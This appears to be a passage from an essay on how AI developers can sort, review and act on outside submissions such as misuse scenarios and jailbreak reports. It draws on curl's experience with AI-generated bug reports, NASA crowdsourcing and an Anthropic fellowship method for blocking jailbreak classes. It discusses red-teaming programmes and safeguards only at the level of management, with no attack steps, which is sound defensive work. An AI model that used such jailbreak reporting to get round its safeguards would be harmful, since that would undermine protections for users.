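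When a developer calls for misuse scenarios, staff can't test the entries by running them. Instead, before the call opens, they can ask their own models for scenarios a hundred times and treat the answers as ideas they already have. An entry that matches one of those answers adds little. For the few entries that look both serious and new, a ten-minute phone call will usually show whether the entrant knows the field they claim to work in, such as payroll.

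Another possible filter is a deposit, which the sender loses if the report is worthless. If the deposit is $D$, the reward is $R$ and the chance of success is $p$, sending a report pays when

$$p > \frac{D}{R+D}$$

A $50 deposit discourages people from trying for a $500 reward unless they have at least a 9% chance of winning it. For a $50,000 reward, the threshold is 0.1%, so the same deposit would barely slow down someone sending machine-generated reports in bulk. It could still put off a student, or anyone who can't easily pay from abroad. A developer that tries deposits should keep the money only when a report is fabricated and return it when an honest sender is wrong.

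Reputation scores, based on how many of a person's earlier reports were valid, let staff read the most reliable senders first. But they also push newcomers to the back of the queue, and an open call exists largely to hear from them. A developer could use scores to order most of the queue and set aside a fifth of its reading time for people with no record. Public shaming would be worse still. Stenberg has defended ridiculing people who waste the team's time, but one of them told him that their professional life was ruined. A reputation for ridicule would discourage the payroll clerks a company wants to hear from.

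Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* reports that, after a steep rise in AI-assisted code changes, Curl also cut the number each contributor may have open at once to two. This is less restrictive than the limits on total entries that lowered the quality of the best idea in Kireyev's simulations, because an able contributor can send another change as soon as staff finish with one.

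Automated sorting works well for grouping similar entries, summarising long ones and running demonstrations. The evidence is much less favourable to letting a model judge how serious something is. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
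|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw | 1 |

The scanner correctly identified something that needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases, but only five were vulnerabilities, partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as one. Expert supervision doesn't eliminate this gap. A security engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl's code and listed 22 issues. Curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* described the work.

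One sign that sorting is failing is that the oldest unread entry gets older every week. Good entries that were wrongly rejected are harder to spot, so someone should reread a random sample of the rejects. The sample has to be fairly large, because if 12 of 100 rejected entries were good, a sample of 20 would still miss all of them about 6% of the time.

### What duplicates are good for

People who use the same tools find the same flaws. Maintainers now receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row. Willy Tarreau, who maintains HAProxy, told colleagues that keeping such flaws secret until a fix is ready had become pointless, since somebody else could publish them the next day. For a safety team, a second report from an unrelated sender is therefore evidence that an attacker could find the flaw too, and a reason to handle it sooner.

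Staff should merge duplicates into one record but keep the count and the names. The overlap can even give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose one group of testers finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and six are on both lists. If the groups worked independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, the second group found 6/20, or 30%, of what the first had found, so its 15 flaws are probably about 30% of the total. The total would then be

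$$\frac{20 \times 15}{6} = 50$$

The two groups together found 29 flaws, which leaves about 21 undiscovered. If both groups used the same AI model, their findings would overlap more and the estimate would be too low. The method also works only when there are more than a handful of flaws, so it suits ordinary jailbreaks better than universal ones.

When staff merge a report into an earlier one as a duplicate because the two look similar, the fix for the earlier flaw may not fix the one in the new report. Rerunning the demonstrations from all the merged reports after a fix would catch this.

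### Reading 300 entries

Suppose a call brings in 300 entries. If two people each spend half an hour on every entry, the first round takes 300 hours. Specialists then spend a total of four hours on each of 30 finalists, which adds 120 hours. The total is 420 hours, or $63,000 at the $150 an hour used for earlier estimates. The two first-round readers would each need nearly four weeks of full-time work.

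A three-minute check of every entry beforehand would take 15 hours. If the check removed 100 duplicates and empty entries, the total would fall to 335 hours. Without the check, doubling the number of entries would raise the total to 720 hours.

The second reader is worth keeping, even though dropping one looks like an obvious saving. In the earlier comparison of staff and outside ideas, a reader whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality picked an idea worth about 1.4 from either group. Averaging the scores of two such readers raises the correlation to 0.63 if their errors are independent. The outside pick is then worth about 1.73 and the staff pick about 1.49. If the two readers' errors are correlated at 0.5, the outside pick is worth only about 1.52. It therefore helps to choose readers from different specialities and have them score alone before they talk.

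### Why busy organisations choose familiar ideas

People who read a large number of suggestions also make a predictable kind of mistake. In *Distant search, narrow attention*, Piezunka and Dahlander (2015) studied how 922 organisations responded to 105,127 suggestions from outsiders. The data came from a company that sells crowdsourcing software, and the organisations included city governments and firms in 14 industries.

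Piezunka and Dahlander used text and network analysis to measure three kinds of distance between a suggestion and the organisation: distance in content, structural distance (roughly, the sender's position among the contributors) and personal distance (roughly, the sender's earlier dealings with the organisation). Each kind separately made the organisation less likely to pay attention to a suggestion, and all three effects grew stronger when suggestions piled up. Greve, a management scholar, concludes that a distant idea has to be truly exceptional to get used under those conditions.

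INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, the researchers' own account, compares this to coming back from holiday to a full inbox and answering the easy messages first. Many organisations also feel pressure to act on a fixed share of suggestions, and the quickest way to meet such a quota is to choose ideas that need little change. The article advises aiming for 100 ideas from very different people instead of 10,000 from anyone.

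The study measured attention, so it doesn't show how many good ideas the organisations lost. Some of the distant ideas they ignored may have been bad. But a developer seeks outside ideas mainly to find what its staff haven't thought of, so even a modest bias towards the familiar harms it more than it would harm a firm collecting complaints about its website.

A safety team can counter the bias through how it scores entries. OpenAI counted uniqueness when it graded the Preparedness Challenge, which helps, but a reader giving a single overall mark can still let other qualities outweigh novelty. The two readers should score novelty separately from value, without seeing the sender's name, and ten of the 30 finalist places should go to the most novel entries that make sense. A reader who dismisses an entry as already known should have to name the document that contains the idea. When entries repeat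 one another as much as they did in the ELK contest, a reader can easily mistake a new idea for another repeat because it resembles the rest.

If the team could have listed the finalists' ideas before the call, that is a sign the call failed. Staff can check this by writing down their own 20 best ideas before the call opens, sealing the list, and comparing it with the finalists afterwards.

### Replying without teaching people to conform

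Dahlander and Piezunka write in *Open to suggestions* that most attempts to draw suggestions from outsiders "wither and die". They argue that an organisation gets more suggestions when it posts its own ideas for discussion and responds to the ones it receives. Replying to 300 entries, at five minutes each, adds 25 hours of work. Each reply should give the decision, one reason, and a date for any further news.

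Feedback can also make later entries more alike. ESMT Berlin's *Businesses unintentionally discourage diverse ideas* describes an analysis of 1.44 million ideas for improving websites, where everyone could see which ideas an organisation had chosen. Organisations that chose consistently tended to favour similar ideas, and over time contributors changed their proposals to match. A sponsor running several rounds should therefore explain its decisions privately, wait until entries close to announce the winners, and change the question before the next round.

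An early sign that this step has failed is that senders write in to ask what happened to their entries. A later sign is that nobody who sent a good entry sends another.

### What NASA's staff did with outside solutions

A winning entry can go unused if the people who should use it don't want it. In *Dismantling Knowledge Boundaries at NASA*, Lifshitz-Assaf (2018) followed 98 scientists and engineers in 28 NASA units from 2009 to 2012. She observed their meetings, read their project documents and held 104 interviews.

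NASA posted 14 of its most important research problems in space life sciences on three crowdsourcing sites, including InnoCentive, with awards of $15,000 to $30,000. More than 3,000 people from 80 countries took part and sent in over 300 solutions. NASA judged that the submissions fully solved three problems and partly solved six. Over the same period, NASA's own staff and contractors worked on the same problems by the usual methods and made no major advance on any of the 14.

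The most striking result was a better way to predict solar storms, which can endanger astronauts. The best existing methods could predict a storm an hour or two ahead with 50% accuracy. A semi-retired radio engineer in rural New Hampshire used data from ground-based radio equipment instead of satellites, and could predict one eight hours ahead with 75% accuracy. His method did even better in NASA's tests.

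Managers expected staff to be delighted. Over the next two years Lifshitz-Assaf sorted people's behaviour as follows:

| Response | Share of staff | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Opened their work fully | 13% | Shared data and problems, and used outside solutions |
| Opened it in part | 30% | Went outside at chosen stages, and tested what came back |
| Pretended to open it | 22% | Ran challenges on minor problems and ignored the answers |
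| Refused | 11% | Left outside solutions untested |
| Not much involved | The rest | |

A developer can learn the most from those who pretended, because they looked like supporters. One lead scientist couldn't find a solution his laboratory had received or remember where he had put it. In another laboratory, colleagues of the scientists taking part didn't know about the open challenges. Overload can't explain all of this, since one scientist who complained of searching through a haystack had been given only six or seven solutions.

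Lifshitz-Assaf traces the split to how people saw their jobs. Many had joined NASA to solve hard problems, and one called the new approach a slap in the face. Others came to think of themselves as people who find solutions, wherever those come from. Managers quickly dealt with the legal and purchasing difficulties that staff complained about, but attitudes didn't change. Age, training, seniority and even earlier success with outside solutions did not explain who accepted them. People who had moved between projects, units and disciplines were more likely to accept outside solutions.

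This is one organisation, and the percentages describe people, not what happened to each solution. Still, alignment researchers also tend to join a developer because they want to solve a hard problem, so they could easily feel the same resentment. Before a call opens, the developer should give it an owner who needs the answer, has time and computing set aside to test it, and preferably has worked in more than one team. Managers should credit staff as fully for using an outsider's idea as for having their own.

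A developer can check whether an owner is doing the job by requiring a written test result for each winning entry within 60 days, even if the result is that the idea failed. This is a better measure than enthusiasm in meetings, which an owner can feign.

### One safeguard that came from outside

The clearest public example of new outside work reaching a safeguard comes from Anthropic's fellowship. A fellow developed a method that can quickly block a whole class of newly discovered jailbreaks after staff have seen only a few examples. Anthropic calls the work "a key component" of its ASL3 deployment safeguards, the stricter protections it uses for models that might help people make weapons such as biological ones.

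The company published this description on a page meant to attract applicants, and it gives no figure there for how many attacks the method has stopped. One example chosen from more than 200 fellows is also weak evidence of how often fellows' research leads to safeguards. But an outsider can at least trace the path from a person to a piece of research to a named set of safeguards.

The fellowship had some advantages over an open call. Someone inside already wanted the result, and the fellow had months to make it work, while a contest entrant usually sends an idea and leaves. A developer could copy part of this by paying the payroll clerk to spend two weeks helping the person writing the test.

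Few other programmes leave such a record. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one for its Preparedness Challenge, biology bounties or Superalignment grants. Any of these may have had more effect than the fellow's method, but nobody outside the company can tell, including people deciding whether to enter the next one.

Even a developer's own staff can lose track of which changes came from outside ideas. If engineers change a filter in March and nobody records why, a manager reviewing the programme in December will find no sign that it had an effect. Each change to a test or safeguard should be recorded with the number of the entry that prompted it and the results of the same test before and after the change.

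### What to record and publish

Curl is a good model for how to account publicly for the reports a project receives. Stenberg counted all 45 of Anthropic's findings, gave the verdict on each group, and admitted that 11 of the bugs were still waiting for a fix. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can dispute a verdict, and kept only the more serious ones private. An AI developer can't handle reports of biological jailbreaks in public, but it can publish counts and let an outside specialist check a sample of the verdicts.

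| Step | What to record | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Entries received, hours spent, age of the oldest unread entry, and good entries found among the rejects | All of these |
| Duplicates | Distinct ideas or flaws, and how many unrelated people sent each | The number of distinct ones |
| Review | Both readers' scores, and whether staff already had the idea | How far the readers agreed, and the share of entries new to staff |
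| Reply | Days to the first reply and to a decision | The median of each, and the slowest |
| Owner | A named person, a deadline and a test result for each winning entry | How many winners staff tested, and how many missed the deadline |
| Change | The test or safeguard affected, with results before and after | The number of changes, with a general description where safe |
| People | Senders' professions, and what they were doing a year later | Totals by profession, and the number hired or funded |

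The most useful figure is probably review hours per change. If the 300 entries led to three changes, each change took 140 hours of reading and cost $21,000 before prizes. A sponsor can compare that with what its own staff would have achieved in the same time. The comparison will be rough, because one change may fix a serious weakness while another adds a question to a test.

A sponsor should announce these measures and a publication date when it opens the call, since it will be tempted to drop any that turn out badly. It can publish the counts six months after the call closes, but changes to safeguards take longer, so it should update the counts in a second report at 18 months. If no entry has changed anything by then, the second report should list the number of changes as zero.
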